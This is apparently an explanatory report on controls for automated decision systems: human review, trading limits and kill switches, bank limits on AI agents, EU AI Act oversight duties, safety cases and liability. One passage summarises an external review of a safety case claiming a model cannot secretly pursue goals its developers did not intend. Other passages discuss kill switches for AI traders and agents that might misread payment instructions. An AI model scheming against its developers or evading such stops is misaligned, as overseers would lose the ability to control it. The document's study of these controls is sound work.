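A person can review an automated decision before it takes effect, after someone affected requests a review, or as a second reviewer. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 eviction orders, 100 are wrong and each review costs $20. One reviewer corrects 70% of the errors. Tenants who request a review bring their own documents, so the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors in their cases.

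| | Reviews | Errors corrected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, before it takes effect | 100,000 | 70 | $2 million |
| On request, if 5% of wronged tenants and 1% of others ask | About 1,000 | 4 | $20,000 |
| On request, if 50% of wronged tenants and 10% of others ask | About 10,000 | 40 | $200,000 |
| Every order, by two people independently | 200,000 | 91 | $4 million |

Reviewing every eviction order in advance also protects tenants who would never ask for a review. Some laws give people a right to review on request, which costs far less per corrected error. But that review has to suspend the eviction, because a successful challenge does little for a tenant who has already lost the home.

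Having a second reviewer check every order would cost an extra $2 million and correct at most 21 more errors, worth $840,000. The gain would be smaller if both reviewers missed the same errors or if the second could see the first one's answer. It makes more sense to use the second reviewer only when the first wants to override the system, which with the earlier figures means about 1,070 orders at a cost of roughly $21,000. This would let through many of the valid orders that the first reviewer wrongly blocked, but it would catch none of the 30 wrong orders that the first reviewer approved.

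## Limits, emergency stops and reversals

Some controls cap how much a system can do, stop it at once or undo what it has done, without anyone having to recognise an error. An organisation can set them without knowing its system's error rate, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. Trading firms have the most experience with such controls, since their programs act too fast for a person to check each order.

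A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the market. A kill switch stops a system's activity at once. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone when prices move too far.

| | Trigger | Who controls it | What happens to open positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, too far from the market price, too fast or too much on top of earlier orders | The broker or trading firm, and separately the exchange | Nothing; it blocks only new orders |
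| Kill switch | A decision by staff, or an automatic rule | The trading firm | The firm cancels its waiting orders but keeps what it has already bought or sold |
| Circuit breaker | A price or index that moves beyond a set percentage | The exchanges | Holders can't sell until trading resumes |

### Pre-trade limits

Since 2011, the US Market Access Rule (SEC Rule 15c3-5) has required brokers that send orders directly to an exchange to set pre-trade limits. Under the text reprinted by Nasdaq, a broker must reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. It must also block orders that appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer whose program malfunctions can't raise its own limit.

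The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), are more specific. The chapter *Resilience of trading systems* requires price collars, which block orders outside a set price range, and caps on the value and volume of each order and on the number of messages a firm can send. A companion regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second.

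Limits on order size, price and total exposure catch different mistakes. Knight Capital's 4 million unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have let them through. A price collar would probably have passed most of them too, since the router was trading close to the latest price. A limit on total exposure would have greatly reduced the loss. Knight had a $2 million limit, but it didn't block orders. If it had, the loss would have been roughly $140,000, since Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions.

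WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes another missing control, a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If customers have asked for 1,000 shares and the router tries to buy 1,100, the comparison would reveal the error whatever the shares are worth.

A firm can set its exposure limit by dividing the loss it can afford by the cost of reversing each dollar of trades. If it can afford to lose $5 million and expects to lose 7% in reversing a mistake, its limit should be about $71 million. The calculation does not include an error rate, but the 7% is a guess, and the true figure would be higher for shares that few people trade.

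A limit also blocks legitimate orders. If a client of this firm wants to buy $90 million of shares, someone has to raise the limit or turn the client away. If staff raise the limit every week for ordinary business, they are likely to raise it for a mistake too, just as the Citigroup trader clicked through the warnings.

### Kill switches

Under Article 12 of the EU regulation, a trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Cancelling orders does not affect shares the firm has already bought, so the regulation also requires arrangements for managing open positions, a way to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading, and a yearly test of both (*Resilience of trading systems*).

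Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute on average. If the losses accrued evenly, a stop after one minute would have prevented about $450 million of the loss, or 98%.

The losses may not have accrued evenly. A firm that has to unwind a larger position moves the price further, so it loses more on each share. If the loss per share grows in proportion to the position, the total loss rises with the square of the time, and the first minute costs very little. But the fault began when the market opened, often a busy time, so the router may have lost more money in the first few minutes than later. Public accounts of the case give only the totals. The table shows the loss at two stopping times under three assumptions, the last of which is deliberately pessimistic.

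| Stop after | Loss accrues evenly | Loss grows with the square of time | Half the loss comes in the first 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million | $46 million |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million | $259 million |
| 45 minutes (no earlier stop) | $460 million | $460 million | $460 million |

Stopping after one minute saves at least 90% of the money in every column, while stopping after ten minutes could save less than half. People rarely diagnose a fault within a minute, and Knight's staff were still looking for the cause when they made the problem worse. An automatic trigger is therefore more useful than a button someone has to press. According to WilmerHale, the SEC faulted Knight for having no control that would halt a system when it behaved abnormally.

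An emergency stop can lose a firm money even when it works. Suppose a program buys $100 million of shares and sells futures at the same time, so that a fall in the market costs nothing overall. If the stop comes after the program has bought all the shares but sold only $40 million of futures, $60 million of the shares are unhedged. A 2% fall in the market then costs the firm $1.2 million, even if the program was working properly. Staff who know this will hesitate to use the emergency stop, so a firm needs to decide in advance who closes the remaining positions and how quickly.

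### Circuit breakers and the missing auctions

During most of the day, US exchanges pause trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close. Each share also has a price band, a set percentage above and below its average price over the previous five minutes, and trades may not take place outside it. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share.

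The first band of the day usually depends on the opening auction, in which the exchange matches orders built up overnight at a single price. On 24 January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) failed to hold this auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 securities. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to maintenance the evening before. Staff meant to shut down the backup trading system, but sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check then failed, partly because the backup was still running. Staff thought they knew why and marked the check as passed.

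The next morning the backup sent out quotes with a price and quantity of zero. The main system treated any share that already had a quote as having finished its auction, so at 9:30 it went straight to ordinary trading in the 2,824 securities. The first trade in each security set its price band.

Suppose a share trades at $50 on other exchanges, but its first NYSE trade is at $45. A 5% price band around that wrong price prevents trades above $47.25. Buyers are willing to pay more, so their bids collect at $47.25, but hardly anyone sells at that price, and trading pauses 15 seconds later. Wrong opening prices like this triggered pauses in 84 securities, even though the circuit breakers worked as intended.

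At 9:48 the exchange announced that all systems were operational. Its staff had confirmed that the quotes justified the 84 pauses, but they had not asked why the bands were so far from the market. They discovered the missing auctions at 10:09, and at 10:53 they still did not know how many securities were affected. The exchange now checks that each auction has taken place and requires a second person's approval before anyone marks a failed check as passed.

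### What a pause costs

A trading pause gives people time to find out why prices are falling, and a five-second one helped to end the Flash Crash. But it also stops people from selling when they need to. An investor who borrowed money to buy shares may have to repay it that day and, if trading in those shares is paused, will sell something else. The selling then spreads to assets unrelated to the original fall.

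A pause can speed up the fall it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a 7% fall closes the market for the day, and the market is already down 5%. A fund that needs $1 million by tomorrow can sell now at a price 2% too low, which costs it $20,000. If it waits and the market closes, it has to take an emergency loan that costs $50,000. Selling now is cheaper if the chance of a closure is above 40%. Each fund that sells pushes the market closer to 7%, which raises the chance of a closure for the others, much as each redemption made staying less attractive in Anand and colleagues' simulated fund.

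The length of the pause matters most here. A closure for the rest of the day gives everyone who needs cash a reason to sell early, but a five-second pause does not. A short pause also does less harm when the alarm is false. However, only programs can react within five seconds, and people need at least a few minutes to find out whether a price is real.

### Cancelling trades or letting them stand

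If a control fails or comes too late, an exchange can still cancel trades. After the missed auctions, exchanges cancelled more than 4,000 trades, including some in a share whose price had swung more than 27% within milliseconds of the opening. The NYSE paid $5.77 million to member firms that claimed for losses. In March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The exchange's owner says the problem has not recurred, according to Bloomberg (2026).

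The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken made the opposite choice and let trades stand after the bitcoin price crashed in its Canadian-dollar market. Kraken keeps a separate list of orders for each currency, so someone selling bitcoin for Canadian dollars can trade only with people buying in Canadian dollars. On Friday 20 November 2026 bitcoin traded there at about C$83,800. Over the next 12 hours it fell 71%, to C$24,250, while in the exchange's US-dollar market it stayed near US$58,000 (UA.News' *Bitcoin on Kraken's Canadian market fell to $17,000*). At the lowest price, a seller received about C$58,000 less per bitcoin than the US-dollar price implied. Kraken said that it had handled the orders properly and found no sign of a break-in, but did not say what had caused the selling (Libnanews' *Bitcoin on Kraken*).

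A circuit breaker like the one for US shares might not have helped much. At a steady rate, the price would have fallen only about 0.9% every five minutes, and a band based on the last five minutes would have moved down with it. The real fall was less even, so a band might have caused some pauses. Comparing the price with the US-dollar market would have raised an alarm within the first hour, when the gap was already about 16%. A similar comparison would have identified the NYSE's bad opening prices.

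Cancelling trades can harm people who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $45 on one exchange and sells them for $50 on another. If the first exchange cancels the purchase, the trader still has to deliver 1,000 shares. If the price has risen to $55, buying them costs $5,000 more than the sale brought in. Buyers who expect cancellations may also stay out of a falling market, which lets prices fall further.

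The case for cancelling trades was stronger at the NYSE than at Kraken. The NYSE had broken its own rule, it could list the affected securities, and the worst prices lasted only a short time. At Kraken, if the exchange's account is right, sellers accepted the prices over half a day, and by the end some buyers might have moved their bitcoin elsewhere. A third option is for the exchange to compensate those who lost money, which lets the innocent trader keep the purchase, but this is fair only when the exchange is at fault.

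### Market-wide stops for AI agents

In a June 2026 speech published as *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need new stops of this kind. She said that current rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly and that agents that respond the same way to the same trigger could amplify a market fall.

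The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations of what makes AI agents herd. Breeden suggested that this work could also explore whether firms should build public policy goals into their agents, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a crash. She did not propose either measure, although CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described the stops as under consideration. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

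It is not obvious who would operate an emergency stop for AI traders. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that an organisation can control every agent in a system it runs alone, but loses that control once its agents deal with those of other organisations. An exchange can pause all trading, but it can't pause only AI trading unless firms label which orders come from AI. Even with labels, switching off AI traders could remove many of the buyers. In the Flash Crash the price fell fastest when buy orders had almost disappeared, so cancelling AI traders' buy orders could deepen a fall caused by something else.

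### Read-only access to bank accounts

Banks have in effect set a spending limit of zero for their customers' AI agents. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup said outside agents may not log in to customer accounts, and the broker Charles Schwab said it blocks them 10 to 20 times a week. Agents can still read balances at the two banks through approved connections, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Schwab is developing a similar connection.

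Banks restrict AI agents partly for a technical reason. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't give it a lower limit or keep a separate log of what it does. Read-only access solves this by giving the agent its own connection. There is little evidence that agents have done much damage so far. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports behind the restrictions don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. The banks are therefore guarding against errors whose frequency nobody knows.

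Banks also stand to lose money if they allow agents, which could move savings from a checking account paying 0.1% to an alternative paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. Restricting agents could cost a customer with $10,000 between $320 and $490 a year in lost interest. Wells Fargo does allow agents but puts the risk on the customer, and Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* covers others that are opening up.

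The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money* warns that an agent could make thousands of transactions overnight, but argues that banks can't keep agents out forever. A bank could instead limit losses from a faulty agent by capping its payments at $200 a day, however many transactions it attempts, and allowing payments only to people the customer has paid before. Bank of America wants a person to authorise any money that leaves an account, which is safer if customers read what they approve. None of these limits prevents an agent with read-only access from giving bad advice that the customer then follows.

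### Caps and waiting periods in lending

A lender can cap its system's daily decisions in the same way. Suppose a lender handles 2,000 applications a day and normally refuses about 800, with a standard deviation of 22. Once the system has refused 900 in a day, the remaining applications wait for a person. Chance alone would almost never push refusals that high. If a faulty update makes the system refuse everyone, it stops after 900 applications. About 540 of these refusals are wrong, compared with 1,200 if it had run all day. Like an alarm on daily approvals, the cap misses small faults. It also delays applicants, some of whom may lose a house to another buyer while they wait.

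Caps are also useful when a new system relies on a basic assumption that nobody has tested. If Australia's welfare department had limited Robodebt to 1,000 debts a month until a court had ruled on income averaging, the scheme would have reached about 53,000 people by November 2019 instead of more than 400,000.

Waiting periods make a decision reversible for a while. US rules generally bar mortgage servicers from starting a foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind on payments. By itself, a delay helps only the people who are still waiting when someone discovers the fault. Wells Fargo's software led to about 1,250 known wrongful foreclosures over eight years, or about 13 a month. An extra four-month hold would have saved about 52 of those homes, or more if someone had used the time to redo the calculation.

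Holding every case is also expensive. A four-month hold on a $200,000 loan at 6% costs about $4,000 in interest. If 1 foreclosure in 1,000 is wrong, each error does $100,000 of harm and the hold corrects half of them, the benefit is $50 a case. Correcting rare errors isn't enough to justify such a hold, although it also gives borrowers time to catch up on payments. A lender can get much of the benefit at little cost by running a second calculation during the months a foreclosure already takes.

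### Stays in court

A court can stay, or suspend, its own order. In US federal courts, the winner of a money judgment generally has to wait 30 days before collecting, and the loser can ask for a longer stay while an appeal is pending. This delay protects someone who was ordered to pay because of a faulty calculation, as long as they discover the error or get a lawyer in time.

Staying a court order can do lasting harm, just as leaving it in force can. Suspending Judge Wingate's order in the Mississippi case would have limited the effect of its invented citations, but it would also have let the state enforce the disputed law against the teachers and students who had sued. In a bail case, suspending a detention order means releasing the defendant. Judges therefore have to weigh the two harms in each case rather than rely on a fixed rule.

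In 2019, Denmark banned phone data from its courts for two months, before anyone knew which records were wrong. This is the closest the courts have come to a trading firm's kill switch. Just as a kill switch stops only pending orders, the ban applied only to pending cases, so it did not help people already convicted.

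## Legal duties and the case for deployment

An organisation can choose most of its own limits and review steps, but the law requires some. In the EU, the most detailed duties for AI in courts and lending are already law but do not apply until December 2027.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a score that a credit agency calculates and a separate company uses to decide on a loan. They exclude software that only values the house offered as security, handles complaints about refusals, or decides how much a client may borrow to buy shares. A wrong valuation, like a wrong score, can lead a lender to refuse a mortgage, so the high-risk category misses some of the software that contributes to refusals.

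AI systems that help a court research a case or apply the law to it are also high-risk, and the European Commission includes systems that draft judgments. *Recital 61*, from the Act's preamble, extends this to bodies that settle disputes outside court if the result has legal effects for the parties. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would probably be high-risk if it operated in the EU. Trading programs are not on the high-risk list. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not treat stock trading as an essential service, so the order limits on trading firms come from separate rules.

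The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people. Horizon, Robodebt and Wells Fargo's fee calculation were software of this kind. A European agency that repeated Robodebt's income averaging in a simple program would probably not break the AI Act, though it might break other laws.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to:

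- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) reads Article 14 as a test of the overseer's ability, so having a person present is not enough if that person can't override the system. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, adding a reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list.

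Regulators will struggle to enforce this. They can check that a bank appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer would notice a wrong refusal among 10,000 correct ones. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on makers neglects the conditions in which reviewers work. For example, the lender decides how many cases a reviewer has to check per hour. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, not when it refuses a loan or drafts a judgment.

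The Commission exempts a system that only summarises medical reports for an official deciding on a benefit, provided that the official reads the reports before deciding. An official with a good summary and many cases waiting will be tempted to skip the reports, so automation makes officials less likely to meet the exemption's condition.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and court systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date applies whether or not the standards are finished, so companies should not expect another extension.

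A system already in use on that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include most courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private lender could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without having to meet these duties. This gives lenders a reason to leave old models alone, although a fault can remain for a long time in software that nobody re-examines, as one did at Wells Fargo.

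### The right to contest an automated decision

Lenders in the EU already have duties under the GDPR, the data protection law that has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

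In its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. This largely closed a loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing and so seemed to let a bank avoid the rule by having an employee accept the score. SCHUFA, the credit agency, had argued that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision. Under that interpretation, an applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

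In a second ruling, in February 2025, the court held that the explanation must let the person affected understand and challenge the decision (Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that an Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. Such an explanation can reveal a debt that belongs to someone else, but it is less likely to reveal a fault in the formula, which looks the same to every applicant.

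A new consumer credit directive also lets borrowers request human review of an automated credit check. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures* gives its implementation date as 20 November 2026.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions, with tighter rules for those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation has to tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which probably includes decisions that a clerk approves without reading the case.

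Like complaints, all these rights help only people who know that something went wrong.

### Bank supervision in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Its bank supervisors have treated faulty models mainly as a risk for banks to manage. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which shaped how US banks check their models. The agencies defined model risk as the potential harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model results. They asked banks to have models challenged by qualified people who had not built them, to monitor models in use, and to compare forecasts with actual outcomes.

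SR 11-7 was guidance rather than law, and it predates LLMs. Its definition of a model, a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, fits a credit score better than a program that drafts a loan officer's summary. Comparing forecasts with outcomes also reveals little about the applicants a bank refused.

### A safety case for small debt claims

An organisation can meet all these duties and still not know whether its system is safe enough to use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power answer that question with a safety case, in which they make a claim about the system, present evidence, and argue that the evidence supports the claim. A doubt that could overturn the argument is called a defeater, and the organisation has to resolve each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

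Suppose a court wants a system to decide debt claims of up to $1,000 from documents alone. It expects 200 claims a working day, or 50,000 a year. The court mainly argues that wrong rulings will cost people no more than $50,000 in a normal year, and that it will reverse the effects of any larger fault before anyone has to pay.

| | Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on errors | Fewer than 1 ruling in 1,000 is wrong | The system made no errors on 3,000 old claims that a panel of judges also decided | The panel may have made the same mistakes |
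| Cap on severity | No ruling exceeds $1,000 | A separate program blocks larger awards | A recorded debt can also damage the loser's credit |
| Detection time | The court finds a shared fault within 30 days | Judges re-examine 20 random rulings a day | They may not recognise the errors |
| Stop | The court can switch the system off at once | Staff practise this every month | Too few judges may be free to take over |
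| Remedy | Nobody pays for 30 days, and the court decides every affected claim again | Court rules and a complete list of rulings | The fault may come to light too late |

If the judges see a tenth of the rulings and recognise 60% of the errors, each wrong ruling has a 6% chance of being found. After 50 wrong rulings, the chance that they have found none is 0.94^50, or about 5%. A fault that causes 10 wrong rulings a day will therefore almost certainly be found within a week or so. One that causes a single wrong ruling a day could go unnoticed for 50 working days, and by then the 30-day hold would have expired for about 29 people.

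The main claim is therefore too strong. The court can promise to act in time only for faults that make more than about 1 ruling in 80 wrong, and it needs a fund to repay people harmed by rarer faults. It could also pause the system whenever a judge finds an error, until someone has checked for a shared cause. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that would mean about three pauses a year.

The cap and the stop have the strongest evidence because the court can test them directly. The detection time depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. The court would have to measure that rate by planting errors, and reviewers often catch a smaller share when errors are rare.

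The bound on errors is the weakest part of the safety case. Many people never answer a claim for a small debt, so the file contains only the creditor's side. If the debt was already paid, the system and the panel will probably both rule for the creditor, and the test will count this as a correct result. The court could learn more by phoning 300 randomly chosen defendants and checking their accounts. Even if it found no errors, this would show only that the error rate is below about 1%. That bound allows 500 wrong rulings a year, ten times as many as the bound in the safety case, but it would be based on whether debts were actually owed rather than on whether the panel agreed with the system.

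### Why product tests are not enough

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outside review can reveal weaknesses in a safety argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They found that 9 of the 11 tests of the model's awareness of its situation measured nearly the same ability, so the evidence was weaker than the number of tests suggested.

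The reviewers concluded that tests of a product can't by themselves justify using a system capable of severe harm. They give four reasons, and although they were reviewing a general-purpose AI model, each applies to the debt court:

- Test results for one version do not cover the next. If the supplier updates the system in March, the 3,000 old claims are evidence about February's system.
- The test itself may be faulty. If the supplier has seen the old claims, it may have trained the system on them.
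- The organisation may weaken its controls under pressure. A court with a growing backlog might raise the limit to $5,000 or stop the daily audits.
- Staff may lack the skill to recognise a problem or the freedom to report one.

The court therefore also needs evidence about its own procedures. It could run each update alongside the old version before switching, and let someone outside the court veto any increase in the limit. This evidence can also lack substance, as Knight Capital's compliance review did.

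Barrett and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for leaving "severe harm" undefined. Their own threshold is $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million falls below this threshold, although they give it as an example of severe harm. A court should set its threshold before collecting evidence, or it may be tempted to choose one that the system meets.

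### Better than people, or safe in the worst case

Suppose judges get 2% of these small claims wrong, or 1,000 a year, and the system gets only 0.1% wrong, or 50 a year. Those who want to compare the system with people would say that the court should start using it now, since nobody demands a safety case for a human judge. Each year of delay leaves another 950 people with a wrong ruling, and others wait months for a hearing.

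The opposing side replies that the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. Naito gives the example of a drug regulator that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications, so that harmful approvals rise by half.

This objection is strong only if the extra decisions would not have been made otherwise. Robodebt, for example, raised debts against people whom no official would have pursued by hand. A cheap debt court might attract claims that creditors now consider too small to file. At an error rate of 0.1%, the number of cases would have to rise twentyfold before the system made as many errors as the judges do. If the true rate is 1%, which the 300 phone calls were too few to rule out, the number would only have to double.

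Faults that affect many rulings at once are harder to dismiss. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes all 50,000 rulings wrong. This raises the average number of wrong rulings by 500 a year, to about 550. The system still makes fewer errors than the judges on average, but it would not if the yearly chance of the fault were above about 1.9%. Testing can't practically distinguish 1% from 1.9%, because by the rule of three it would take about 158 years without a fault to rule out the higher figure.

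An automated system could make 50,000 errors in its worst year, while judges who err independently would make about 1,000 nearly every year. Rehearing 50,000 claims at 20 minutes each would occupy ten judges for a year, and meanwhile people would be paying debts they did not owe. The harm to each person is the same whether one ruling is wrong or 50,000 are, but the court can correct only so many at once, which is the main reason for a separate limit on the worst outcome.

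Supporters of the system can reasonably reply that human judges share faults too, as the Horizon convictions showed. They can also reply that if the court has to prove that no shared fault exists, it will never use the system, however many errors the judges make.

The second answer fails if the limit applies to the size of a fault instead of its probability. The court could give the system a third of the claims at first. This would forgo about 630 of the 950 corrections a year, but a fault could spoil at most a third of the rulings, and enough judges would stay in practice to take over. The daily audits and the 30-day hold limit the damage further and have far smaller drawbacks than waiting for proof.

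Comparing a system with people is therefore a sensible way to decide whether to use it, and the number of decisions a court hands over at once should depend on how much harm the court could still undo. Both tests can favour using the system soon for small debts, but they can conflict for prison sentences, because neither compensation nor a rehearing can give back time spent in prison.

Articles 14 and 22 apply whether or not a system makes fewer mistakes than people. An applicant refused by an excellent model has the same right to contest the decision as one refused by a poor model.

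### Who pays for an error

A person harmed by an AI-written ruling usually can't recover money from the judge. In August 2026 a federal court in Nevada dismissed a claim against a state judge who had allegedly relied entirely on AI. The plaintiff argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so the usual immunity should not apply. Eugene Volokh explains in Reason that the court disagreed because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and that it did not decide whether the allegation was true. The harmed person can still appeal or seek disciplinary action against the judge, but neither provides compensation. A court that adopts a system like the one for small debts should therefore set up its repayment fund in advance.

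Banks are trying to place the risk of AI agents on customers. In November 2026 Ally Bank warned that an agent might misunderstand an instruction and cause large losses, and Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase gave similar warnings, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). If a customer tells an agent to pay a plumber $300 and it pays $3,000, the bank can argue that the customer authorised the agent. Such a warning does not automatically override federal law, which limits customers' losses from unauthorised transfers. That protection is weaker when customers have given someone else their login details, and it is unclear how this exception applies to software.

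EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. The rules let a court presume that a product, including software, was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. This is almost the reverse of the English presumption that a computer was working. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate someone for a wrongly refused loan. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

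A court or lender can instead ask its supplier to promise payment for errors. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models how large such a promise must be. If a client loses v and can prove a fraction θ of the failures, the promised payment L has to satisfy

v ÷ θ ≤ L ≤ the smaller of K and m × v

where K is the money the supplier can actually pay and m is the largest multiple of the loss that courts will enforce. A client who can prove 80% of failures needs a promise of 1.25 times the loss. If the client's checking program runs on the same model as the supplier's system and misses half of those failures, the promise has to be 2.5 times the loss. Courts may refuse to enforce that much because they regard it as a penalty.

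Insurance could raise K, but some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover in January 2026. Insurers have reason to be cautious because one fault can affect many customers at once. An insurer that covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year, expects to pay about $10 million. If all the lenders use the same model, a single fault could cost the insurer $1 billion.

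Without insurance, a supplier can keep its promise to pay compensation only until its own money runs out. If the debt court's supplier has $5 million and has promised $2,500 for each wrong ruling, it can pay for 2,000 of them. A fault that made every ruling wrong would use up the money in ten working days.
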